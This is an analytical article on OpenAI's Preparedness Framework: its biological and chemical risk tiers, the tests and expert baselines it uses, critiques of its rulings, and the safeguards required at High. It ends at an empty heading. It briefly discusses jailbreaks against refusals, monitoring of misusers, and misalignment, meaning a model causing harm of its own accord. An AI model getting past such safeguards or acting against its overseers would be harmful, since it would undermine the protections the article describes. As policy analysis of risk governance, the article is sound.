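# OpenAI's Critical-tier biological and chemical determinations under its Preparedness Framework

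## How OpenAI grades biological and chemical capability

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for checking its AI models for capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe and deciding what protections those models need. OpenAI issued the first version, labelled a beta, on December 18, 2023, and the second on April 15, 2025. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was redrafting the policy after its model GPT-6 Astra came close to the top grade for cyberattack capability.

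The framework has covered biological and chemical weapons from the start. OpenAI tests its major models in this field, grades them, and reports the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model's release. The highest grade is Critical, followed by High. The framework is aimed at catastrophic risks, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines as those that could do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people.

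A model's grade depends on whom it could help and on what that person could then make. An expert who wants to reproduce a known pathogen already has most of the necessary skill, so a model that speeds up the work makes only a small difference. OpenAI added that experts have reputations, which they presumably want to keep. A model that lets a beginner do the same work is more dangerous, because there are far more beginners than experts. The novelty of the threat also matters, because vaccines and other defences exist for some known agents but may be weak or missing for a new one.

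OpenAI's staff have used the same distinction to explain which danger they expect first. In June 2025 Fortune (2025) quoted Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that AI was not yet creating wholly unknown biological threats. His more immediate concern was "novice uplift", the extra ability that a person with limited scientific knowledge gains from a model. A model could be excellent at teaching established laboratory methods but of little use in designing anything new, so a test of its teaching gives only indirect evidence about its ability to design.

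### The tiers of December 2023

The first framework put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats in a single category with four tiers. A model was Low if the information it could provide was about as useful as what people could already find in textbooks or through search engines. It was Medium if it gave existing experts in relevant advanced fields "meaningfully improved assistance" that made them better able to create a known threat. One example of such assistance was tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and seldom write down.

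A model was rated High if it met either of two conditions. The first was that it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat vector, meaning a new agent or a new means of causing harm. The second was that it gave meaningfully improved assistance that enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant field (OpenAI's example was an introductory undergraduate biology course) to create a CBRN threat. OpenAI justified the first condition as an early warning, since even a weak novel threat would suggest that catastrophic ones were coming. It justified the second by concern about wider access to CBRN threats, especially biological and chemical ones, because their materials are easier to get than those for nuclear weapons.

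Critical had three clauses, again with any one sufficient:

- The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector, comparable for instance to a new Class A biological agent. That is a label from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for agents with high mortality and easy transmission.
- The model gives meaningfully improved assistance that enables anyone at all to create a known CBRN threat.
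- People can connect the model to tools and equipment, and it then completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel CBRN threat without human intervention.

OpenAI included these clauses because it believed a new agent this severe could kill millions of people, a model able to help anyone would extend access as far as possible, and automation would allow attacks on an unprecedented scale.

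High and Critical differ mostly by degree. At Critical, the "novel" threat is also "highly dangerous", and the person the model helps can be anyone, rather than someone with basic training. Only Critical has a clause on automation. OpenAI did not say how to distinguish a weak novel threat from a highly dangerous one, and it called its thresholds speculative. The document's scorecard was a template with placeholders for results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, changed the boundary so that High now covers novices and known threats, while Critical covers experts developing novel threats, or a model that works unaided.

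### What a grade allowed

OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score after mitigation was Medium or below, and could develop a model further only if that score was High or below. Mitigation covers anything that lowers the risk, such as training the model to refuse, removing dangerous material from its training data, or limiting access to trusted users. OpenAI planned to run the same tests on versions of each model with and without these measures, to produce pre-mitigation and post-mitigation scores.

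OpenAI could release a model that scored High before mitigation if it first brought the risk down to Medium. It noted that limiting release to trusted parties might achieve this. It also had to tighten its security by the time the model reached High, so that nobody could steal the model and use it without the safeguards. If the model stayed at High after mitigation, OpenAI could continue training it but not release it.

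If a model scored Critical before mitigation, OpenAI committed to having enough mitigations in place during development to bring the risk down to High, regardless of its release plans. Work to make the model safer could continue in the meantime. OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not begin Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. A forecast that a model would reach Critical could be enough to trigger these measures. In one of the document's example scenarios, about cybersecurity, staff discover a better prompting technique and project that a model will reach Critical within six months. The chief executive agrees, and training stops until mitigations are ready.

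The post-mitigation score turned out to be a weak measure. The system card for OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini (OpenAI, 2025) reported that the safety-trained version reliably refused a set of long questions about biological threats. OpenAI's advisers still gave that version the same Medium grade as the version without safety training, as a precaution. A few months later, OpenAI dropped the method and described rerunning capability tests on a safeguarded model as a flawed approach.

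### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI has graded models in roughly the same way since 2023, and the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework describes the process in most detail. OpenAI first runs scalable evaluations, which are automated tests whose scores stand in for a capability that is hard to observe directly. For each test, it sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score it will treat as a sign that the model may have reached a tier. Staff then put the results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how readers interpret them.

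The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has reached a tier and recommend the matching safeguards, or find that it has not and recommend no further action. If the evidence is not enough to decide, the group can ask for a deep dive, which may involve having specialists try to get dangerous help from the model (red-teaming), commissioning an outside evaluator, or running a laboratory study. OpenAI describes the final judgment as holistic. The group considers how sound the tests are as well as the scores, so a score above an indicative threshold does not automatically lead to a higher grade.

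The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, with or without the group's participation. Leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who decides the group's position when necessary. The board of directors sits above leadership, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports. The document gives the power to reverse decisions to "the Board", which also held it in 2023. Nobody outside the company has a vote, although OpenAI may consult outside experts and promises to publish its test results and reasoning for major releases.

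### Why the scores are a lower bound, and what refusals do to them

OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound on what a model can do. A score reflects how the model performed with particular prompts, tools and time limits. OpenAI said that further fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) could get more out of it. People who work with a model for weeks or months might also gain more from it than participants in a short study, according to OpenAI. To get closer to a model's full capability, the 2025 framework commits the company to testing at the highest capability settings, with the best scaffolding available at the time.

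A finding that a model lacks a capability is harder to defend than a finding that it has one, because a low score may instead mean that the testers failed to bring the ability out. A high score shows that the model can do at least that well on the test.

Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI trains the models it releases to decline dangerous questions, and a refusal earns no marks even if the model could have answered. One remedy is to test a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse, which OpenAI called "pre-mitigation" in its earlier system cards. Such versions are imperfect substitutes because they are trained differently from the released model and do not always score higher. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI recorded 18% for the non-refusing o3-mini and 23% for the version it launched.

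The other remedy is a refusal-adjusted score, for which OpenAI identifies refusals and counts them as correct answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 63% on a 60-question test of tacit knowledge before adjustment and 90% after it, a difference of 16 questions. The adjustment raised the score from below the 80% threshold to above it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, instead leaves refused questions out of the total. Applied to the same results, its method would give 38 correct answers out of 44, or about 86%.

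OpenAI describes the adjusted score as a conservative upper bound and its scores as a lower bound, but the two phrases refer to different quantities. The adjusted score is the most the model could have earned on that test, in that set-up, if it had answered every question it refused. It does not limit what the model might do with better tools or more patient users.

### The four tests for High

By 2026 OpenAI had settled on four automated tests for the High tier. It based them on its hypothesis that a main obstacle for novices trying to create a known threat is learning to work in a laboratory, especially acquiring tacit knowledge and learning to work out why an experiment has failed. All four tests concern biology. OpenAI prioritizes biological threats because they are potentially more severe than chemical ones, and it uses the biological results as indicators for the whole biological and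 chemical category.

| Test | What it measures | Format and scoring | Human baseline used as the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal troubleshooting virology | Diagnosing problems in virology experiments, sometimes with an image | 322 questions; credit only for choosing every true statement and no false one | 31% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Correcting serious errors inserted into published laboratory protocols | 108 short-answer questions | 54% |
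| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Know-how obscure to anyone outside the field or without hands-on experience | 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding realistic errors in unpublished protocols that scientists have used themselves | 156 short-answer questions on 52 protocols | 36.4% |

OpenAI derived the thresholds in different ways. For the virology test, SecureBio recruited 36 experts, whose average score was 22.1%. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% as an estimate of the 80th percentile. The 36.4% threshold for TroubleshootingBench is also an 80th percentile score, from 12 experts with PhDs. The 80% threshold for the tacit knowledge test is a consensus score, which OpenAI calculated by grading the most common expert answer to each question.

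The choice of baseline matters because pooling answers cancels out individual mistakes, so a consensus usually beats most of the people who contribute to it. On the tacit knowledge test, the 80th-percentile expert scored 63%, while the consensus scored 80%. When OpenAI compared its models in January 2025, all except the released version of o3-mini beat 63%, and none beat 80%. By the individual baseline, OpenAI's models had passed this test well before the company treated any of them as High.

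OpenAI has described the 54% figure for ProtocolQA in two ways. In the o3-mini card, it called 54% the consensus baseline and gave the median expert's score as 42%. It still called 54% the consensus in the July 2025 system card for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it called 54% the 80th percentile of experts. All three cards refer to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. A consensus and a percentile could coincide, but they are different measurements, so the label affects what it means for a model to score below 54%.

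The format of OpenAI's virology test has changed, so scores from early 2025 and 2026 are not comparable. The o3-mini result came from questions with one correct choice each. The later format requires a model to pick out all the true statements, which makes it much harder to pass by guessing. OpenAI's 2025 cards describe 350 questions, and the ChatGPT Agent card uses an average human score of 40% for comparison.

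Another limitation is that all four tests measure how well a model answers questions, while the definition of High depends on what a novice could do with the answers. The examples in OpenAI's 2023 template scorecard came closer to the definition because they compared people who had a search engine with people who had both a search engine and a model. Such studies are slow and expensive, and OpenAI now releases models too often to run one each time. It routinely uses the automated tests and, when it has human studies, uses them as a check.

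### Meeting a tier, being treated as if at one, and being ruled out

OpenAI words its verdicts in several ways that are easy to confuse. When it says a model meets a tier, it means the model has the capability in that tier's definition. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical tier for cybersecurity.

Treating a model as High is a weaker claim about the evidence than concluding that it is High, but the consequences for safeguards are the same. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High while stating that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. It used nearly the same words a month later for the reasoning model in its GPT-5 release. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to satisfy Californian and European law, reports that the company has treated models as over a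 threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

A finding that OpenAI "cannot rule out" a capability level can precede a firmer one. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Four weeks later it concluded that the model met the threshold. OpenAI is also not always consistent about which claim it is making. In the summary of its preparedness findings, it wrote that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry, but in the detailed assessment it wrote that it was treating the model as High as a precaution. The second wording fits the evidence better, because OpenAI added that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

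A rule-out is a finding that a model does not reach a tier. OpenAI notes that some evaluations can help rule out a tier even though passing them does not establish that a model has reached it. A model that cannot troubleshoot an experiment is unlikely to get a novice through one, but a model that can troubleshoot may still fail the novice at another step. Such rule-outs rely on low scores, which OpenAI regards as lower bounds on capability, so their reliability depends on how thoroughly evaluators tried to elicit the capability.

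OpenAI has ruled out the Critical tier in biology both by testing for it and by implication, through a lower grade. It tested Astra for Critical capability and reported scores below every threshold in its current set. It graded o3-mini Medium, two tiers below Critical. OpenAI listed an exercise in which experts probed o3-mini for help designing novel weapons, but its summary of the grade covered only experts reproducing known threats and non-experts who lacked laboratory skills, and included no separate finding on Critical.

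## o1: rated Medium under the first framework

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first "reasoning" model, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI rated it Medium for CBRN threats; in August it had rated its previous main model, GPT-4o, Low. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons* reported OpenAI's explanation that the o1 models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but that non-experts could not use them to create one.

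Medium was the highest grade OpenAI had yet given in this category, as Firstpost reported in *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons, comes with 'medium risk'* (2024). That headline went well beyond the company's finding. OpenAI released the full o1 model on December 5, 2024, and again rated it Medium. It gave o3-mini the same grade on January 31, 2025, writing that making a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skills "that the models cannot yet replace."

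A Medium rating allowed release, but OpenAI still took precautions, such as filtering sensitive material from the training data and monitoring more closely for CBRN misuse.

### Which version of o1 OpenAI tested

The December rating rests partly on tests of a model that OpenAI did not release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI had run its preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint, a version saved before training finished. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon confirmed this and added that the earlier checkpoint was worse at following instructions and the released model was better. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI on December 11 which results applied to the released model, and had received no substantive answer two days later.

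Testing a weaker version of a model makes a low rating more likely. Even so, Mowshowitz, who harshly criticized the system card, would have been surprised if the released o1 had turned out to be High in any category. He thought it more likely that OpenAI had missed one or two Medium ratings outside the CBRN category. The o3-mini system card partly fixes the problem, because OpenAI took its comparison scores for models already in use from their latest versions.

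### The evidence that the models helped experts

The o3-mini card describes three tests that use long written questions about biological threats, from the first idea for an attack to the release of an agent. OpenAI wrote the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous agents in national security work. For all three tests, the important results came from versions of the models that did not refuse to answer.

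In the simplest of the three, an AI model marked the answers against a rubric, and OpenAI checked its marking against a biosecurity expert's. On four of the five stages of an attack, o3-mini either doubled GPT-4o's pass rate or passed more than 20% of the time. OpenAI concluded that its models could pull together this sort of information "quite well" and that the test was close to saturation, the point at which it no longer distinguishes between models. The bar was fairly low, though, because GPT-4o had scored close to 0% on the long questions in OpenAI's September results, and a model could double that score and still do poorly.

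For the second test, OpenAI recruited 46 biology experts to compare models' answers with human experts' answers, and collected thousands of their judgments. OpenAI drew the human answers at random from the three best that experts with internet access had given in an earlier study. The evaluators judged which answer was more accurate, which was easier to understand, and which procedure would be easier to carry out in a laboratory. The non-refusing o3-mini beat both the non-refusing o1 and the human answers on all three criteria.

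For the third, seven biology experts spent a week answering the questions with o3-mini's help. All seven found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. Four said it sped up their searches and gave them information they would not have found online, while one valued it mainly as a starting point. The model also made things up at times. OpenAI had described this test as a comparison of how well experts answer with and without the model, but it reported only their impressions and gave no scores for either condition.

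These results reasonably support the part of the Medium rating that concerns experts, but they raise slight doubt about the part that concerns non-experts. If experts judge a model's instructions easier to carry out than those of a good human expert, a beginner might find them easier too. But the evaluators only read the procedures and nobody tried to follow one, so the claim about non-experts depended on tests of practical laboratory knowledge.

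### Righetti's objection

Luca Righetti, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined those tests in autumn 2024, writing in a personal capacity. He argued that OpenAI's published results could not show that o1-preview was below High, and he doubted that OpenAI knew whether it was. He did not argue that the model was High.

OpenAI had no results from novices working in a laboratory, so it relied on written tests instead. Righetti reasoned that a written test can support the claim that a model gives novices no meaningful help only if the test is clearly easier than coaching a novice through real laboratory work and the model clearly fails it. He applied this standard to the three multiple-choice tests that OpenAI had cited for o1-preview.

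| Test | What it asks | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | What went wrong in a laboratory protocol | 74.5% for a near-final version, 81% for the final one | About 79%, with internet access |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Know-how that is rarely written down | 69.1% for a near-final version | No figure from OpenAI at the time |
| Cloning Scenarios | The outcome of multi-step work with DNA | 39.4% for a near-final version | About 60%, with specialist software |

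Righetti thought a clear failure on ProtocolQA would have been solid evidence for OpenAI, but o1-preview did about as well as the experts. The expert score came from the researchers who built the test, and OpenAI had not presented it alongside its own results. On the tacit knowledge test, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether 69.1% was a pass. GPT-4o had scored 66.7%, so the test barely distinguished a model OpenAI rated Low from one it rated Medium.

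Only Cloning Scenarios showed a clear gap between the experts and o1-preview, and Righetti doubted how much it meant. The test is meant to measure how well a model can help professional biologists with their work, and each question takes experts between ten minutes and an hour. Some threats don't involve such work, so a model could fail this test and still be useful to a novice. The experts also had software that o1-preview lacked, and they could break a problem into parts, while the model had to answer in one go.

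Righetti had another reason to distrust scores from testing a model alone. In an earlier OpenAI test with long biology questions, novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% when they also had GPT-4o. Yet OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o alone scored near zero. Righetti acknowledged that the company may have changed the questions or the marking between the two tests, but the figures suggest that a person and a model together can do much better than either alone.

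### How the objection fares against later numbers

OpenAI seems never to have answered Righetti directly. The o3-mini card did, however, fill two of the gaps he had pointed to.

It supplied expert baselines for the tacit knowledge test, 63% for a strong individual and 80% for the consensus, which partly support him. The non-refusing o3-mini scored 68%, the best of the models OpenAI compared, though all of them scored close together. Assuming the test had not changed since September, o1-preview's 69.1% also beat most individual experts. These scores look like failures only against the consensus baseline, and a novice without a model to consult would be lucky to have even one expert's help.

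The new version of ProtocolQA, which removes the answer choices, supports OpenAI's case much more strongly. The non-refusing o3-mini scored 18% and the released o3-mini 23%, about the same as o1 and o1-preview, while the median expert scored 42%. Models that had seemed level with experts on the multiple-choice version scored about half as high as the median expert on this one.

This is the best published evidence for OpenAI's claim about non-experts, though it doesn't fully meet Righetti's standard. Writing out a correction is harder than choosing one, so failing the new version is weaker evidence of a model's limits than failing the old one would have been. A novice at the bench could also describe what happened, try a suggestion and ask again. And a non-refusing model that scores below the version with safety training may not have shown its full ability.

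Two other troubleshooting tests in the card suggest the opposite. On SecureBio's virology questions, then still in the single-choice format, o1 scored 59% and o3-mini 53%, both above the average human score. On BioLP-Bench, which has 800 short-answer questions about 11 laboratory protocols, both versions of o3-mini reached the expert baseline of 38.4%. That baseline may be easy to reach. Igor Ivanov, who created the benchmark, said he could afford only graduate students as experts. He was also troubled that models with similar scores on ProtocolQA could differ widely on BioLP-Bench, since the two are supposed to measure much the same thing. GPT-4o and an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53% and 48% on ProtocolQA, but 17% and 7% on BioLP-Bench.

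Government testers also examined the remaining gap, in Cloning Scenarios. The US and British AI safety institutes had access to o1 before its release, and their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), gives the US results in biology. The US institute ran o1 on 33 cloning questions with basic software for handling DNA sequences. The software alone made little difference, but when the testers ran each question 20 times and took the most common answer, o1 matched the human experts. The one clear failure on Righetti's list therefore disappeared within three months, though with a newer model and a more generous method.

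The same testers found o1 weaker than experts on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, which seems to contradict the OpenAI figures that Righetti used. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because US AISI and UK AISI credited the human experts with a random guess on each question they skipped, which raised the human score. Their early copy of o1 also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. A shorter summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, describes o1's biology results as generally comparable to those of the best models the institutes tested alongside it, including o1-preview. UK AISI did not publish its own biology findings.

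US AISI declined to draw the same conclusion as OpenAI. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that, without better tests and laboratory studies of people using the model, how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risk remained uncertain. Multiple-choice tests were useful mainly when they exposed large gaps in a model's knowledge. Those gaps have since closed on most public tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows models overtaking experts on one biology benchmark after another. The benchmarks it tracks include ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios.

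### The missing laboratory study

OpenAI had planned a more direct test. In July 2024, Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) reported that the company and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, would study whether AI could help someone without molecular biology skills do basic laboratory tasks. OpenAI said the study would cover models such as GPT-4o, which could see the work through a camera and guide a person by voice. Righetti noted that OpenAI released o1-preview before this work was finished and without any preliminary results.

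That choice is easier to understand given how long such studies take. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025), a pilot with a similar design, assigned a routine task with bacteria to Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a laboratory. It compared those who had a reasoning model with a control group that had only the internet. The researchers warned that such studies are hard to do well and can take months to plan and run.

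OpenAI may well have been right about o1 and novices. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a later laboratory trial that found no large effect from AI on novices' work, only signs of modest help. Many experts had predicted more. But this evidence did not exist in 2024, when OpenAI stated its conclusion about non-experts without much hedging. The company soon became more cautious. In its next card, the *Deep research System Card*, it judged its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and it later conceded in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon.

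### Whether any test aimed at Critical

OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1 Medium, two levels below Critical, so it could rule out Critical without a separate finding. That inference is stronger for some parts of the Critical definition than for others.

The inference from falling short of High to falling short of Critical is strongest for known threats. Critical required a model to enable anyone to make one, and a model that cannot do this for a person with basic biology training cannot do it for everyone. All the evidence about novices therefore counts against Critical even more strongly than against High, since a model slightly below High, or even slightly above it, could still be far from enabling someone with no training to make a weapon.

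The same logic holds in principle for novel threats, since a model that cannot help an expert develop any new threat cannot help with a highly dangerous one. But this requires showing that the model cannot help with any new threat, and OpenAI's published reasons for the Medium grade did not address that. High had no condition matching a model that completes the whole process unaided, so a finding that a model was below High did not logically rule out that capability. OpenAI had some evidence on this question from tests in which models operated biological software and ordering websites, and it concluded that they could not yet fully automate such work.

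Most of OpenAI's biological testing had focused on known threats from the beginning. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the study from which the long written questions were derived, prioritized information about existing agents, so it could not have shown whether a model could help invent new ones. It found that GPT-4 gave experts and students at most a mild improvement in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

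One test in the o3-mini card came closer. The last of the ten chemical and biological evaluations OpenAI listed there was a "structured expert probing campaign" on novel design. It tested whether models give meaningful help, beyond existing resources, in designing chemical or biological threats that are both new and feasible. It is the only one of the ten that addresses novel weapons, and the only one without its own section or a reported result. The card does not include the number of experts who took part, a rating or a statement that the model fell short.

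Even a published result might not have settled the matter. "Novel and feasible" fits the 2023 definition of High at least as well as the definition of Critical, which also required the threat to be highly dangerous. A negative result would have ruled out both levels, but after a positive one OpenAI would still have had to judge how severe the threat was without a written standard.

In the card, OpenAI did report in full a similar exercise on nuclear and radiological weapons. Ten experts, trained on the definitions of all four tiers, held 123 conversations with the non-refusing o3-mini and graded each one. They rated 61 Low, 54 Medium, 8 High and none Critical, although all four grades were available. Later reviewers lowered all eight High ratings. OpenAI warned that its lack of access to classified information limited what the exercise could establish about nuclear weapons. It published no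 such tally in the card for the chemical and biological design study, and its next card, for deep research, no longer listed that study among the tests.

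## The April 2025 revision of the two tiers

The second version of the Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, kept the names High and Critical but used them for two kinds of danger, rather than mostly for two levels of danger as in 2023. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes a High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a Critical capability as one that could introduce "unprecedented new pathways".

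The April 2025 revision also defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 version had the same dollar figure but referred only to "many individuals".

### The new definitions

A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices, meaning anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Assistance is counterfactual if the novice could not have done as well without it. OpenAI's baseline for comparison is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. At this tier, OpenAI is concerned that terrorists and other non-state groups would attack more often, using threats that already exist.

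A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as a new agent comparable to those in the CDC's Class A. It also reaches Critical if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

The two tiers differ in novelty and automation. Severity alone does not separate them, because known Class A agents are also deadly and easy to transmit, yet a model that helps a novice make one counts as High.

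OpenAI did not say how many novices a model must help to count as High. If one novice in a thousand succeeds with the model and none succeeds without it, the model has enabled someone, but hardly novices in general. OpenAI also set no limit on the time, money or number of attempts a novice may use. These gaps matter because so many people have a basic technical background that even a tiny success rate could produce many capable attackers. The automated tests cannot settle whether a model helps enough novices, because their scores cannot be converted into the share of novices who would succeed.

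The Critical definition is even looser. Its clause on experts contains no 2021 baseline or reference to counterfactual help. Experts differ greatly in ability, and the clause does not specify how much of the achievement has to come from the model.

### The two versions compared

| What the model can do | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Give help no better than textbooks or search engines | Low | No tier |
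| Help existing experts create a known threat | Medium | No tier |
| Enable people with basic training to create a threat | High, for any CBRN threat | High, for known biological or chemical threats, compared with 2021 tools |
| Enable an expert to develop any novel threat | High | No tier, unless the threat is highly dangerous |
| Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat | Critical | Critical |
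| Enable anyone at all to create a known threat | Critical | High; no separate clause |
| Complete the whole cycle without human intervention | Critical, for any regulated or novel CBRN threat | Critical, for regulated or novel biological threats only |

In 2023, a model qualified as High if it enabled an expert to make any novel threat, however weak, but that is no longer enough. A model that enables anyone at all to make a known threat was Critical in 2023 and is now only High.

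The twelve-entry change log OpenAI attached to the document doesn't include either change. It records only the general distinction between increasing an existing risk and creating a new one. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the log because it was incomplete.

The general distinction accounts for the clause about anyone at all. People can already make known threats, so a model that extends this ability to everyone widens an existing route, however drastically. The distinction explains the clause about weak novel threats less well, because even a weak new agent is a new route. OpenAI most likely left these agents out because they would not kill thousands of people. But in 2023 it had included them as an early warning of worse threats, rather than for the harm they would do, and the 2025 version has nothing in their place.

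Mowshowitz welcomed the new biological and chemical definitions as stronger and more sensible. They are simpler, but the table gives less support to "stronger", since most of the changes make a tier narrower and only the fixed baseline clearly makes one easier to reach. In his review of the first version, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, he had complained that the Critical thresholds "seem too high". By that standard, the revision went in the wrong direction, because it removed one of the three ways for a model to become Critical in this field.

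### Models whose grade changes

A model that could coach people with no scientific training through making a known agent, but could not design anything new, would be Critical under the first version of the framework. OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk to High while still developing the model, and to Medium before releasing it. The same model would be High under the second version, and OpenAI could release it with sufficient safeguards.

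This is the most important of the changes, because the model in the example is a better version of one that just reaches High. As models improve at teaching, they can go from helping a few talented beginners to helping everyone while staying in the High tier. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has to consider the level of capability when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, but in 2023 a rule would have applied instead of the group's judgment.

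A model with the opposite strengths would be poor at coaching beginners but could help an expert create a new agent that is only mildly dangerous. It would be High under the 2023 version and have no grade under the 2025 version. If its design skills improved until the agent was highly dangerous, it would be Critical under both. Under the 2025 version, however, it would have gone from no grade to Critical without passing through High, so the safeguards that come with High would not have been compulsory before it reached Critical.

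A model that could use connected laboratory equipment to make a regulated chemical weapon agent without human help met the 2023 definition of Critical. Under the 2025 definitions it is probably High, because the clause on automation mentions only biological threats. This assumes that a novice could own and switch on the equipment. The model would be Critical only if it also enabled an expert to develop something new and highly dangerous. OpenAI did not explain the narrower wording, which may be a by-product of its decision to concentrate on biology.

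### Why falling short of High now shows less about Critical

These examples affect how far a rating below High can rule out Critical. Under the 2023 definitions, a model below High automatically did not meet the Critical clause on experts.

Under the 2025 definitions, a model that meets Critical no longer necessarily meets High. High covers helping novices with known threats, and a model could fail to get any novice through that work yet be excellent at helping an expert design a new threat. Critical's automation clause is closer to High, because a model that could make a known agent unaided would also greatly help any novice with the equipment.

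Abilities tend to go together, so a model that could help experts invent new agents would probably also do well at troubleshooting experiments. Very poor scores on the tests for High are therefore still evidence that a model has not reached Critical. But that inference now depends on an empirical tendency, and it gets weaker as a model's scores get closer to the thresholds.

OpenAI's procedure nevertheless lets the Safety Advisory Group rule out both tiers at once, without asking for more evidence, if a model's scores stay below their indicative thresholds. OpenAI did not commit to a separate set of tests for Critical. Its one worked example of a biological evaluation covers how well a model provides information useful for making a weapon and how well it uses tools such as websites that sell materials, but not the design of new agents. When automated tests suggest that a model may be near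 Critical, the group can choose whether to ask for a deeper investigation.

### What a High grade now requires

OpenAI wrote that its models had so far been safe to release because they were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology, even without safeguards. It justified the new rules by saying that it expected this to change soon and would then need safeguards it could depend on.

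Once a model reaches High in biology and chemistry, OpenAI must protect it against theft during development and have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company. Staff first identify the plausible ways someone could use the model to cause severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, decide how to measure whether each works, and set a level it has to reach. The results go into a Safeguards Report, and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

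OpenAI can make its case with one or more of three claims:

- Malicious users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, because it refuses and withstands jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals).
- Monitoring will catch such users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm.
- The people with access are trustworthy, for instance because OpenAI has verified who they are.

The revision no longer requires a model's score to fall to Medium once safeguards are in place. OpenAI can publicly rate a model High and still sell it, provided its leadership accepts that the safeguards are sufficient.

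Mowshowitz called this both "a rather large retreat on the commitments" and "not a functional change". The two remarks are compatible. Under both versions, safeguards could make a dangerous model releasable, so little had changed in practice. But the first version did not describe those safeguards, and Mowshowitz had hoped that writing down a plan would make OpenAI see that they were inadequate and that it had to remove the capability itself. OpenAI instead wrote that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability."

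For biology, each side has a point. A model uses the same knowledge to rescue a novice's failed experiment as it does to help a student or a vaccine researcher, so removing that knowledge would hurt them all. But safeguards work only until someone gets past them. Mowshowitz accepted that OpenAI's measures would make misuse "a lot harder", but thought they would mainly delay it, especially if a model was well above the High threshold and the public had access to it for a long time.

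The standard, "sufficiently minimize the risk," could describe the right amount of protection for a model of any capability. OpenAI gave examples of evidence it might use, such as how much effort expert testers need to break a safeguard and how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak, but set no figure for any of them. OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient, advised by a group whose members it appoints. Mowshowitz concluded that the document did not bind the company, because leadership could overrule the group or rewrite the text, and he noted that OpenAI had rewritten it right before releasing its next major model, o3.

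A High rating in biology also does not directly trigger safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model causes harm of its own accord, although a High rating in cybersecurity does for large-scale use inside the company. Mowshowitz found this inconsistent because OpenAI had written that several of its categories carry this risk. In a separate section on models that act alone for long periods, however, OpenAI listed a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" for any model at High or Critical.

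### What a Critical grade now requires

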